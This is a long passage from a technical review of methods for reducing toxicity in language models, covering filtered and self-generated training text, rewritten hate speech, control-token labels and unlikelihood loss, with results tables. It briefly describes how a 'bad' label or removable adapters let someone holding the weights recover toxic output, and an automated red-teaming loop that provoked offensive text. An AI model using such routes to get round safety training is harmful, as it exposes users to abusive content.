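Leftover toxicity is weaker evidence of incomplete forgetting than it looks, because even a model with no memory of toxic documents would produce some toxic text on this test. Welbl and colleagues trained a model from scratch on C4 after removing every document with a toxicity score above 0.05. The model had very little toxic text to forget, but it still produced at least one toxic continuation for 41% of toxic prompts. This could be because a long document with a low score can contain a toxic sentence, a model can copy a swearword from the prompt, or the classifier makes mistakes. The retrained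 GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 59% of toxic prompts, which is closer to 41% than to the untreated GPT-2's 88%, although the GPT-2 and C4 models differ in size and training data.

A more direct test would compare how well the retrained model predicts toxic text with how well a model that never saw any does. Welbl and colleagues provide half of this comparison. On toxic documents, their unfiltered model had a loss of 2.62 per token, and the model trained on the most strictly filtered text had a loss of 3.52. On average, the filtered model gave each token of toxic text about two fifths of the probability that the unfiltered one did. If DAPT had erased GPT-2's knowledge of toxic text, its loss on such text should have risen by a similar amount. Gehman and colleagues published perplexities for general web text and for its non-toxic part, but not for toxic text alone, so their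 measurements are not enough to support the claim of erasure.

### How strict the filter needs to be

Gehman and colleagues did not report trying any cut-off other than 2%. Park and Rudzicz (2022), in *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus*, compared it with 5%. They took a random third of OpenWebText, scored it for toxicity, and trained one copy of GPT-2 on the least toxic 2% and another on the least toxic 5%. They kept the model size, number of epochs, batch size and learning rate from the original experiment.

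They also trained two copies on the most toxic 2% and 5% of the text, and their main proposal was to use these copies during generation. Before each token, the program compares the probabilities that the main model and the toxic copy give to a word. If the toxic copy's probability is higher by d, the program multiplies the main model's probability by exp(−100d). For example, if a word has a probability of 0.02 in the main model and 0.05 in the toxic copy, d is 0.03 and the main model's probability drops to about 0.001. The program then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one.

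Park and Rudzicz tested on the 1,225 prompts that had produced highly toxic text from all five untreated models in the original study. They measured the share of prompts with a toxic continuation, apparently generating only one per prompt, so their figures are not comparable with toxicity probabilities over 25 attempts.

| Main model | Clean training text | Toxic continuations | With a toxic copy trained on the top 5% | With a toxic copy trained on the top 2% |
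|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, untreated | none | 38.9% | 29.5% | 32.0% |
| DAPT, least toxic 2% | 290 MB | 16.5% | 9.2% | 8.8% |
| DAPT, least toxic 5% | 722 MB | 11.2% | 6.1% | 5.8% |

With the 2% cut-off, toxic continuations fell by 58%, close to the reduction that the equal-rate formula gives for the original experiment, even though the prompts here were especially difficult. The toxic copies cut the remaining toxicity by about 45%, which suggests that clean text alone had left a good deal of avoidable toxicity.

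The looser filter did better than the stricter one on all eight of the Perspective API attributes that Park and Rudzicz measured, including insults (7.9% against 12.4%) and threats (6.8% against 7.6%). With about 1,200 prompts, the gap in overall toxicity is too large to be sampling error, but they trained only one model per cut-off, and another run might have given somewhat different results.

This result could be due to the amount of text or the number of updates, rather than to the slightly higher toxicity of the 5% set. That set was about two and a half times as large as the stricter one, so three passes through it involved two and a half times as many updates. It contained roughly 130,000 documents (5% of a third of OpenWebText), not far short of the number that Gehman and colleagues obtained by taking 2% of the whole collection. The stricter set had only about 50,000. Separating the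 effect of strictness from that of quantity would require training on equal amounts of text from both sets, which Park and Rudzicz did not do. They concluded that there was no consensus on the best size or toxicity level for the training text.

Welbl and colleagues varied strictness in a different setting, pretraining from scratch. They removed documents scoring above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 and gave every model the same number of training steps:

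| Highest score allowed | Documents kept | Toxicity probability: toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

Here a stricter filter leaves less text, so the amount of text can't explain the improvement. Toxicity fell at every step when the models had a prompt, and at every step except the 0.1 cut-off when they had none. The first step, a limit of 0.2, removed 15% of C4 documents, although only 0.6% score 0.5 or more, the usual threshold for toxicity. Most of the removed documents were therefore not toxic by that standard, but some probably contained toxic passages that had little effect on the score for the whole document.

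The two experiments cover different ranges of toxicity scores. Even the strictest limit in the DeepMind study, 0.05, is looser than the highest score in the original 2% set, 0.032, assuming the classifier changed little between the studies. Going from unfiltered web text to documents scoring below 0.05 clearly mattered. There is no evidence that a stricter filter helps among documents that are already that clean, and Park and Rudzicz's results suggest that adding text may help more than filtering more strictly.

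## Choosing the clean text: model-written, hand-written and rewritten corpora

Gehman and colleagues filtered their clean text from the web, which limited them to documents people had already written. Later groups had a model write the text, hired a professional writer, or rewrote toxic text to make it milder. Their training sets ranged from 80 short answers to 100,000 documents, and the cleanest text did not always produce the least toxic model.

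### Training a model on its own output

Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, had the model write its own training text. They called the method SGEAT, short for self-generation enabled domain-adaptive training. The most effective version works like this:

1. The model writes 100,000 documents of up to 1,000 tokens without a prompt.
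2. The Perspective API scores them, and the researchers keep the least toxic quarter.
3. The researchers cut each of these 25,000 documents in half and use the first half as a prompt. The model writes four new continuations for each prompt.
4. The API scores the 100,000 new texts, and the researchers keep the least toxic half.
5. The model trains on these 50,000 texts for three epochs with the ordinary next-token loss.

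In a simpler version, the researchers filter the unprompted documents from step 1 and train on those. In another, they generate every document from one hand-written prompt that describes the text as "kind, respectful, and reasonable". Wang and colleagues used a 1.3-billion-parameter model to compare all three versions with filtered web text and with online comments that people had labelled non-toxic. In the table, perplexity is measured on held-out pretraining text, and accuracy is an average over nine tests of reading and common sense.

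| Training text | Documents | Average toxicity of the text | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untreated model) | – | – | 0.59 | 10.18 | 54.3% |
| Comments labelled non-toxic | 144,000 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 11.51 | 54.6% |
| Least toxic web text | 150,000 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 10.40 | 54.7% |
| Own text, one hand-written prompt | 50,000 | 0.03 | 0.43 | 11.14 | 54.7% |
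| Own text, no prompt | 50,000 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 11.22 | 54.6% |
| Own text, prompted with its own mild text | 50,000 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 11.19 | 54.4% |

The model's own text reduced toxicity more than web text did, even though it had a third as many documents and a higher average toxicity score. Variety seems to matter as well as cleanliness. When Wang and colleagues generated the whole training set from the single least toxic prompt, its average toxicity was close to zero, but the retrained model still had a toxicity probability of 0.52. The texts from the hand-written prompt were also repetitive, with only 7% of their word pairs distinct, compared with 28% for the unprompted texts and 34% for web text. Phrasing the prompt as a negation ("does not contain rude, disrespectful, and unreasonable languages") raised the toxicity probability to 0.62.

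Human judges confirmed the ranking but found smaller differences. Wang and colleagues showed crowdworkers the continuation that the API had rated most toxic for each of 300 prompts. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the average human score was 0.44 before fine-tuning, 0.38 after training on web text and 0.36 after training on its own text. The API's scores were 0.57, 0.47 and 0.43. With 300 prompts, the 0.02 gap between the human scores for the two kinds of training text could be chance, but self-generated text did better at all five model sizes the group tested.

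Steering with DExperts brought the same model's toxicity probability down much further, to 0.18, but its perplexity rose to 19.87 and its accuracy fell to 46.2%, slightly worse than an untreated model a tenth of its size. Another approach was to train the model on its own text, then let it generate up to four continuations per prompt, stopping at the first non-toxic one. This lowered toxicity probability to 0.21 without raising perplexity beyond the effect of the training, but generation could take up to four times as long.

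### Why a model's own text should suit it

Wang and colleagues attributed their results partly to exposure bias. In training, a model predicts each token from the real text before it, but when it generates text, it predicts each token from its own earlier output. A small oddity in that output can therefore lead it into contexts that were absent from training. Training the model on its own text corrects its predictions in the contexts it reaches during generation.

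There is also a mathematical reason to expect a model's own text to disturb it less. Let p(x) be the probability that the model writes document x, and let P(A) be the total probability of all the documents that pass the filter. The average training gradient over the documents that pass is

Σ_{x in A} [p(x) / P(A)] · ∇ log p(x) = ∇ log P(A)

because p(x) · ∇ log p(x) equals ∇p(x). The first training step therefore pushes the weights only towards making the model's output more likely to pass the filter. If everything passed, P(A) would be 1 and the average gradient would be zero. Web text also pulls the model towards the subjects and style of the chosen documents.

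Self-generated text damaged the 1.3-billion-parameter model more than web text did, as measured by perplexity, contrary to what this reasoning suggests. It raised perplexity by 1.01, compared with 0.22 for web text. Perplexity also rose by 0.91 on the least toxic tenth of the held-out text, so the model wasn't just getting worse at predicting abuse.

One likely cause is the sampling method. The formula assumes that the model samples from its full probability distribution, but Wang and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which discards the least likely tokens. A model trained on the resulting text learns to give rare words even less probability, so it predicts human writing less well. Errors in the generated text may also contribute. When the researchers trained a 126-million-parameter model on text from the 1.3-billion-parameter one, its perplexity rose by 1.00, compared with 1.79 when it was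 trained on its own text. Toxicity fell slightly less, as expected from exposure bias.

Mixing equal numbers of self-generated and web documents gave intermediate results. Expected maximum toxicity was 0.46, compared with 0.43 for self-generated text and 0.47 for web text, and perplexity was 10.67. The choice between the two sources depends on how much a developer values low toxicity over accurate prediction of ordinary text.

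### Larger models

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on five models pretrained on the same text. The largest had 530 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3.

| Parameters | Toxicity probability: untreated | Web text | Own text | Perplexity: untreated | Web text | Own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 17.76 | 17.97 | 19.55 |
| 357 million | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 13.18 | 13.33 | 14.39 |
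| 1.3 billion | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 10.18 | 10.40 | 11.19 |
| 8.3 billion | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 7.86 | 8.12 | 8.91 |
| 530 billion | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 6.27 | 7.32 | 7.86 |

Before fine-tuning, the models were almost equally toxic, as GPT-2 and GPT-3 had been, but the larger ones were harder to detoxify. By the equal-rate formula, training on self-generated text removed about 57% of the smallest model's toxic continuations and about 37% of the largest model's. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in the four smaller models. In the largest, it fell from 64.6% to 63.4% after training on web text and to 62.6% after training on self-generated text.

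The trend is uneven. With self-generated text, toxicity probability hardly changed between 357 million and 8.3 billion parameters, a 23-fold increase in size. The biggest changes are at the two ends of the size range, and the researchers trained the 530-billion-parameter model at half the learning rate of the others, which could account for some of its remaining toxicity. But its perplexity also rose by a quarter, the largest proportional increase in the table, so the training clearly changed the model.

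Doubling the largest model's self-generated text to 100,000 documents lowered its toxicity probability from 0.43 to 0.41 and barely affected perplexity. Training for five epochs instead of three lowered toxicity probability to 0.39, but perplexity rose to 9.63 and accuracy fell to 58.8%, both worse than the untreated 8.3-billion-parameter model's.

### Training a few added parameters

Training all the weights of a very large model is expensive, so Wang and colleagues also tried two methods that freeze them and train only added parameters. Adapters are small layers inserted throughout the network, and they have almost no effect at the start of training. Prefix-tuning adds trainable vectors in front of the input, where they act somewhat like a prompt that isn't made of words.

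Training all the weights of the 1.3-billion-parameter model on filtered web text gave a toxicity probability of 0.43. The best adapters reached 0.45 with almost the same perplexity. Prefix-tuning reached only 0.48 to 0.50, and longer prefixes increased perplexity without reducing toxicity. Wang and colleagues suggested that a long prefix gives the model too much irrelevant context.

Adapters had a clearer advantage over training all the weights on the 530-billion-parameter model. With self-generated text, they gave a toxicity probability of 0.41, a perplexity of 7.22 and an accuracy of 63.3%, compared with 0.43, 7.86 and 62.6% for training all the weights. At 8.3 billion parameters there was hardly any difference. Adapters leave the original weights unchanged, so anyone who can remove the adapters can recover the untreated model.

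### Eighty hand-written answers

Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, used a far smaller training set. At OpenAI, they chose eight sensitive subjects, including health, injustice, relationships and terrorism, and wrote the position GPT-3 should take on each. On human characteristics, for example, it should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective.

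They then wrote 80 questions and hired a professional writer to answer them in 40 to 340 words each. Seventy questions covered broad topics such as history, science and government policy. The other ten were on subjects the model had handled badly, such as "What makes a person beautiful?" The set contained at most about 27,000 words. Two passes through it took 40 updates for most of the models, compared with about 890 in the original experiment on GPT-2.

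Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. As a control, they trained other copies on 100 passages of similar length from books and Wikipedia. They asked each model 40 new questions about the sensitive subjects and collected three answers to each. The Perspective API scored the answers. Three human raters, who did not know which model had written each answer, also rated from 1 to 5 how well it matched the intended position.

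Training on the hand-written answers lowered average toxicity and raised human ratings at every model size. The largest model improved most, going from the highest average toxicity before training to the lowest afterwards. Copies trained on books and Wikipedia fell between the untreated and values-trained models on toxicity, so good prose alone helped somewhat. Only six of the 40 test questions resembled anything in the training set. Solaiman and Dennison speculated that the models were drawing on similar text from their pretraining, in which case training on the 80 answers mostly made GPT-3 favor an attitude it could already express.

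The largest model lost little ability. In 12 of 18 tests, including arithmetic and reading tasks, its accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the untreated model's, and the largest difference was under three points. But the answers introduced some new stereotypes. When the researchers asked for descriptions of Jewish people, derogatory words were no longer among the most common, but "intelligence" became prominent.

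These results seem to conflict with the finding that larger models are harder to detoxify, but the tests were very different. Solaiman and Dennison tested their models with questions formatted like the training examples, while Wang and colleagues had theirs complete half-sentences from the web, many of them abusive. A larger model may be better at learning from a few examples how to answer a certain kind of question, without becoming much less likely to finish an insult. Neither group ran the other's test, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

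Hand-written answers also make the developers' values explicit, whereas a toxicity filter leaves them implicit in a classifier. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) lists the method as promising but stresses that the outcome depends on the values and experiences of the engineers, writers and raters. Solaiman and Dennison acknowledged that their positions came from an American perspective and would not suit every culture.

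### Text from one model for use on others

Training sets of a few hundred texts returned in 2025 with *UniDetox*, this time written by a model. Its developers first fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 XL on 25,150 examples of hate speech. They then generated text that the original model considered much more likely than the toxic copy did, using the score

s(x) = log p_base(x) − log p_toxic(x)

To keep the text readable, the program considered only tokens with at least a tenth of the probability of the most likely one.

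A short derivation shows why such text might detoxify a model. Let τ be the change in the weights that turned GPT-2 XL into its toxic copy. If τ is small, then

log p_toxic(x) ≈ log p_base(x) + τ · ∇ log p_base(x)

and therefore

s(x) ≈ −τ · ∇ log p_base(x)

Training on x moves the weights along ∇ log p_base(x). A high score means this direction points away from τ, so training partly reverses the change that would have made the model toxic. The derivation applies only to GPT-2 XL, because τ and the gradient both refer to its weights. For use on other models, the developers relied on image classification research, where small synthetic training sets had worked across different architectures.

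The experiments support that hope, though the model also lost considerable variety and accuracy. *UniDetox* tested on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about social groups, and scored the output with the open classifier Detoxify, so its figures are not comparable with the toxicity probabilities above. Training LLaMA2-7B on 640 texts from GPT-2 XL lowered its toxicity probability from 0.58 to 0.29. Its share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.42 to 0.24, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, fell from 41.7% to 36.3%. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the model lost about a third of its margin over chance.

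Much of the effect came from making many passes through a small set of texts at a high learning rate. Reaching a toxicity probability of 0.29 took 3,000 updates of eight texts each, or about 38 passes through the set. With a learning rate one fifth as high and more updates, the probability fell only to 0.55, hardly better than the 0.57 from ordinary GPT-2 XL samples.

### Rewriting the toxic text

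In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote hate speech instead of replacing it. This puts mild wording into contexts where abuse is likely. A filter that selects clean documents mostly removes such contexts. They instructed Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to rewrite each text and steered it with an even smaller model fine-tuned on the hate speech.

At each token, the program measures the distance δ between the two models' probabilities and converts it into a strength between 0 and 1:

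α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

From a vocabulary of V tokens, the program selects about αV tokens that the toxic model favours most compared with the rewriter. It lowers each one's logit by α times the size of the toxic model's logit for that token. When the two models disagree more, α is larger, so the program lowers more logits and lowers each one further. It produces 18 versions of every text, with varying degrees of randomness, and chooses the one that best combines low toxicity with similarity in meaning to the original.

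Shao and colleagues fine-tuned six models on 640 rewritten texts and compared the results with the *UniDetox* texts, again using ToxiGen and Detoxify:

| Model | Toxicity probability: untreated | Text from GPT-2 XL | Rewritten text | MMLU: untreated | Text from GPT-2 XL | Rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 31.8% | 31.6% | 30.8% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 40.9% | 38.7% | 38.6% |
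| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 34.1% | 30.6% | 32.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 39.3% | 34.7% | 35.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 49.4% | 43.8% | 46.4% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 47.2% | 38.5% | 44.2% |

Rewritten text gave the lowest toxicity for every model, usually with a smaller loss on MMLU than text from GPT-2 XL. The rewriting method may matter less than it seems from these figures. Text rewritten with an older form of steering lowered LLaMA2-7B's toxicity probability to 0.15, and text rewritten with instructions alone lowered it to 0.25. With instructions alone, however, GPT-2 XL's toxicity probability was still 0.48.

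The published rewrites show that preserving a sentence's meaning can also preserve its harmful content. One sentence used a slur to claim that Jewish people were in charge, and its rewrite, "the Jews have taken control", removed the slur but kept the conspiracy theory. Another rewrite turned a threat to stab a family into a wish to "intervene harshly".

The treated models' writing also became less fluent, less varied and shorter. For GPT-2 XL, perplexity measured with LLaMA2-7B rose from 17.5 to 21.5, and the share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.43 to 0.22. On prompts about the groups that the training text covered, average length fell from 17.9 to 16.4 tokens. Empty continuations rose from 723 to 1,073 out of 63,625, and continuations of one to ten tokens rose from 2,182 to 4,713.

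An empty continuation can't be toxic, and a very short one has little room for an insult. Together, their share of all continuations rose by about 4.5 percentage points. By the equal-rate formula, the share of toxic continuations fell by only about 2.3 points, from 3.1% to 0.8%. If GPT-2 XL now tends to stop where it used to become abusive, shorter output could explain much of the improvement. Shao and colleagues did not test this. They did report a 40% drop in words typical of the original hate speech, but the list of those words includes "just", "think" and "black" as well as insults.

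They also recommend using the rewritten text in pretraining, so that models never learn the toxic version. However, they only fine-tuned models that were already pretrained on ordinary web text.

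## Training with labels for toxic and non-toxic text

Attribute-conditioned training keeps toxic text in the further training data and labels it, whereas filtering, hand-writing and rewriting all keep it out. The researcher puts a control token, a special symbol meaning "toxic" or "non-toxic", in front of each training text and trains the model with the ordinary next-token loss. To generate text, the user puts the non-toxic token in front of the prompt. If the model has learned which kind of text follows each token, it should continue the prompt with non-toxic text.

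### From film reviews to control codes

The method began as a way to control style. Ficler and Goldberg (2017), in *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, labelled 2.8 million sentences from film reviews with six properties, including length, sentiment and whether the writer used a personal voice. Most labels came from simple rules, such as counting a sentence as personal if it contained "I" or "my". Ficler and Goldberg fed the labels to a small neural network along with each word.

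With the correct labels, the network's perplexity on new sentences was 23.3, compared with 24.4 for a network trained without labels. The network had learned to use some labels more than others. Giving it the wrong label for personal voice raised perplexity to 27.5, while the wrong label for sentiment raised it only to 24.3.

Ficler and Goldberg also trained separate networks only on sentences with the wanted properties, which is essentially filtering. When they wanted only a few properties and many sentences matched, these networks could predict such sentences better than the network trained with labels. Labels worked better for combinations of many properties, because few sentences had all of them. Toxicity is a single property and non-toxic text is plentiful, so this result favours filtering.

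Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, used labels throughout the pretraining of a model with 1.63 billion parameters. Their labels mostly recorded where a text came from, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular Reddit community. With label c in front, the model learns the probability of text x as

p(x | c) = Πₜ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, c)

The label is part of the context for every token, including the first. When the prompt was "A knife", the label for horror stories led to a scene with a weeping spider, and the label for reviews led to a four-star product review.

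### A weak result on GPT-2

Gehman and colleagues applied the method to toxicity. They randomly sampled about 150,000 web documents, put a token in front of each marking it as toxic or non-toxic, and trained GPT-2 on them with the same settings as for DAPT. The table's figures for single continuations are estimates from the equal-rate formula.

| Prompts | Toxicity probability: untreated | Labels | DAPT | Toxic share of continuations (estimate): untreated | Labels | DAPT |
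|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 8.1% | 7.1% | 3.5% |
| Non-toxic | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 2.6% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| None | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 1.6% | 1.2% | 0.4% |

Training with labels reduced the number of toxic continuations by only about an eighth when the model was given a prompt, and by about a quarter when it wasn't. It also raised perplexity on web text to 18.9, compared with 18.6 for DAPT.

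The most likely explanation is that the labels carried very little information. Only 2.1% of documents in this collection score 0.5 or more for toxicity. If Gehman and colleagues used that threshold for the labels, about 3,200 documents had the toxic token and the other 98% had the non-toxic one, so the non-toxic token gave the model little information about the text that followed it.

Information theory puts a limit on how much such a label can help. On average, knowing the label can't lower the total loss on a document by more than the label's entropy:

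−0.021 · ln 0.021 − 0.979 · ln 0.979 ≈ 0.10

The documents average very roughly 1,000 tokens, so using the label could lower the model's loss of about 2.9 per token by at most about 0.0001. In the film reviews, the fall in perplexity from 24.4 to 23.3 corresponds to a drop in loss of about 0.046 per token, hundreds of times as much. Training therefore put very little pressure on GPT-2's weights to respond to the label.

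Labels split at that threshold would have had a limited effect even if the model had learned them perfectly, because it would have written like a model trained on every document scoring below 0.5. The DAPT documents all scored below about 0.03. The experiment therefore compared a loose definition of "non-toxic" with a very strict one, as well as labels with filtering. A fairer test would have been to train with labels on the balanced set of very toxic and very clean documents that Gehman and colleagues used for vocabulary shifting.

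Toxic prompts may also have weakened the label's effect somewhat, since the label is only a single token, but this can't be the main problem. The prompts averaged only 12 tokens, and the label did little even when there was no prompt. It also removed about the same proportion of toxic continuations for toxic prompts as for non-toxic ones.

The two label tokens were also added only after GPT-2 had finished pretraining, so the model had just 890 or so updates of 512 documents each to learn them. Keskar and colleagues trained with labels for 800,000 updates of 1,024 sequences each. Experiments on chatbots and on pretraining better show how much this mattered.

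### Safety labels and safe replies in chatbots

At Facebook, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, labelled individual replies in Reddit conversations. (This is a different team from the Xu and colleagues who measured perplexity on toxic tweets.) A classifier judged whether each reply was safe, and the researchers added the label to the end of the conversation that came before it. They trained a 400-million-parameter model from scratch in this way, and did the same with labels for styles such as "calm" and "hostile". A second classifier and a list of offensive words then checked the models' replies to new Reddit conversations:

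| Label in use | Replies the classifier flagged | Replies with listed words |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 6.1% | 0.9% |
| Calm | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| No label (comparison model) | 16.1% | 4.2% |
| Unsafe | 74.4% | 22.8% |
| Hostile | 81.4% | 39.1% |

The safe label cut flagged replies by more than 60%, a much larger reduction than labels had produced with GPT-2. Unsafe examples were far more common here, with the classifier flagging 16.5% of the human-written Reddit replies. When Xu and colleagues instead used safety labels to fine-tune an already trained 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot, flagged replies fell only from 10.0% to 8.0%. This fits the idea that labels work less well when added late, although the two models also differed in size and previous training.

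Human judges rated the style labels less favorably. Xu and colleagues tested several models on 180 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something offensive. The judges found 60.0% of replies acceptable with the calm label and 62.2% for the comparison model, so the label did not help. With the hostile label, the figure fell to 21.1%. Xu and colleagues did not run this test on the safe label.

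Xu and colleagues had more success with replacing replies in the training data. Whenever the classifier flagged either the last message or the reply to it, they replaced the reply with an offer to change the subject, such as "How about we talk about Paddleboarding?" They kept the abusive messages because, they argued, a chatbot trained only on clean conversations would not learn how to answer abuse and might copy it.

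Fine-tuning the 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot on these conversations lowered the share of its replies that the classifier flagged from 10.0% to 0.9%, but 66.1% of its replies now offered to change the subject. Giving the safe replies a third of the weight in training reduced subject changes to 29.3% of replies but raised flagged replies to 3.3%. In polite conversations, the more cautious version changed the subject only 0.2% of the time, and people found it about as engaging as the original chatbot.

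On the 180 provocative conversations, acceptable replies rose from 55.0% to 75.6%. Leaving the chatbot unchanged and using the same classifier to intercept unsafe messages did better, at 87.2%. However, nobody can remove the built-in replies by switching off a separate filter.

### Labels from the start of pretraining

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues tested labels much more thoroughly. They pretrained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on 3.3 billion tokens of varied text. For toxicity, the "human preferences" were scores that Detoxify, the open classifier, gave to each sentence. They then put a "good" or "bad" token in front of nearly every sentence. The threshold for "bad" was a toxicity score of only about 0.0006, so many harmless sentences probably got that label too.

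They compared labels with ordinary pretraining and four other ways of using the scores. After pretraining, they fine-tuned each model on eight language-understanding tasks from a benchmark called GLUE to see what it had learned:

| Method | What it does with toxic text | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | Trains on it like any other text | 72.1 |
| Labels | Trains on it after a "bad" token | 71.4 |
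| Filtering | Drops documents with high average scores | 71.0 |
| Unlikelihood loss | Lowers the probability of its tokens | 68.8 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Gives it less weight, relative to a predicted score | 66.0 |
| Reward-weighted regression | Gives it less weight | 58.2 |

Without a prompt, text from the ordinary model had an average toxicity score of 0.0141, compared with 0.0011 for the model trained with labels, a reduction of about 92%. Training with labels gave the lowest toxicity of all the methods and the output closest to GPT-3's, a similarity that Korbak and colleagues used as a rough sign of general ability. The differences in GLUE scores between ordinary pretraining, labels and filtering are small enough to be mostly noise. Detoxify was used both to label the training text and to grade the output, so the toxicity result has the same risk of circularity as DAPT's.

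The two weighting methods reduced toxicity only slightly. Reward-weighted regression had little effect because it still trained the model to imitate toxic sentences. It weighted each sentence by exp(−s), where s is the sentence's toxicity score between 0 and 1, so even the most toxic sentence counted 37% as much as a completely clean one. Both methods also used batches 16 times as large as the others, so they made far fewer updates for the same amount of text, which may explain some of their low GLUE scores.

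Training with labels also worked fairly well against hostile prompts. Over ten rounds, Korbak and colleagues had another language model write prompts designed to provoke offensive text, using the most effective prompts as examples for the next round. Continuations of the worst prompt they found had an average toxicity of 0.96 for the ordinary model and 0.16 for the model trained with labels, which was given a single "good" token before the prompt.

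### Early labels or simply more labels

Korbak and colleagues tested whether labels need to come early by taking ordinary models that had completed half or nine tenths of their pretraining and using labels for the rest. Both ended up more toxic than the model trained with labels from the start, and the model with labels for only the last tenth was the most toxic. They found the same order when they used labels to stop models revealing personal information. The average score, where lower is better, was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels for the second half and 0.0023 with labels for the last tenth.

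Korbak and colleagues concluded that it is better to train a model to behave well from the start than to let it learn bad behaviour and then try to undo it. However, the models that received labels earlier also received more of them. Separating the effect of timing from the effect of quantity would require giving one model its labels early and another the same number late. Korbak and colleagues describe the result as closely tied to the amount of feedback. They also mention that Google later got good results on toxicity by labelling only a fraction of the pretraining data for its PaLM 2 model, so labelling everything may be unnecessary.

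Some of the difference came from adding new label tokens to a model that had already been trained. Because the labels were unfamiliar, toxicity and general ability both got noticeably worse for about the first 100 million tokens of fine-tuning. The GPT-2 experiment by Gehman and colleagues used at most about 450 million tokens, with a learning rate a tenth of the one Korbak and colleagues chose for fine-tuning on toxicity. The model may have gone through much of that training before it learned what the two labels meant.

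Korbak and colleagues found that labels worked substantially better on sentences than on whole documents. Most sentences in a long document labeled toxic are harmless, and a long document labeled non-toxic still contains some harmful ones. The weak GPT-2 result is therefore best explained by the labels being few, coarse and introduced late, and doesn't show that labels are a poor method in general. Quark, a reinforcement learning method from 2022, uses similar tokens to mark different levels of reward.

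### What happens with the other label

Attribute-conditioned training was never meant to remove toxic text from the model. The loss rewards accurate prediction after both labels, so a well-trained model is as good as it can be at writing toxic text after the toxic one. By the rules of probability, the untreated distribution is still there as a mixture of the two:

p(x) = p(toxic) · p(x | toxic) + p(non-toxic) · p(x | non-toxic)

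The non-toxic label selects one part of this mixture. Korbak and colleagues kept toxic text in the training data so that the model could learn from it without imitating it when used.

Keeping the toxic part has a practical benefit, because the model can also recognise toxic text. Keskar and colleagues used Bayes' rule to estimate which label best fitted a given passage:

p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) · p(c)

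The steering method GeDi relies on the same calculation.

Anyone who can choose the label can also ask for toxic text. In the Facebook experiment, 74.4% of replies were flagged when the model was given the unsafe label, over four times the rate of the model trained without labels. A labelled model can therefore be easier to misuse than an untreated one, since a single token can produce toxic text that would otherwise require a carefully chosen prompt. Gehman and colleagues and Korbak and colleagues did not report toxicity with their toxic or bad labels, so the size of this effect in their models is unclear.

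A model trained with a label before every sentence can also produce the bad label by itself, partway through a text. Korbak and colleagues prevented this in the toxicity experiments by setting the probability of both labels to zero during generation. A company that hosts the model can do the same, and can add the good label to every prompt and remove any label a user types. Someone who has downloaded the weights can undo all of these measures. Deleting the bad label from the vocabulary before release would remove the simplest way to make the model produce toxic text, but it would leave the rest of the network unchanged, including whatever it learned about toxic text.

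## Training against toxic examples

Training on clean text does little to correct a model that is partway through generating an angry rant, because clean text contains few rants. Researchers can address this by also using toxic text as negative examples, with a loss that trains the model to make that text less likely. The main difficulty is that a penalty strong enough to suppress toxic text can also ruin the model.

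### The unlikelihood loss

The best-known penalty of this kind began as a cure for repetition. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, studied models that always choose the most likely next words and tend to get stuck in loops. If p is the probability that the model gives to an unwanted token, the unlikelihood loss for that token is

−log(1 − p)

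The penalty is 4.6 when p is 0.99, 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.01 when p is 0.01. The training program adds up the penalties for all the unwanted tokens at a position and multiplies the sum by a strength setting α. It then adds the result to the ordinary loss, which still rewards the correct next token.

A program can find repeated tokens automatically. Welleck and colleagues had the model write continuations during training and penalised each word that belonged to a repeated four-word sequence. In continuations from a model trained on Wikipedia articles, 44% of four-word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. Applying the penalty during the main training and then for another 1,500 updates lowered this to 6%, while perplexity rose from 25.6 to 26.7. Fine-tuning an already trained GPT-2 with the same method reduced repeats from 51% to 4%.

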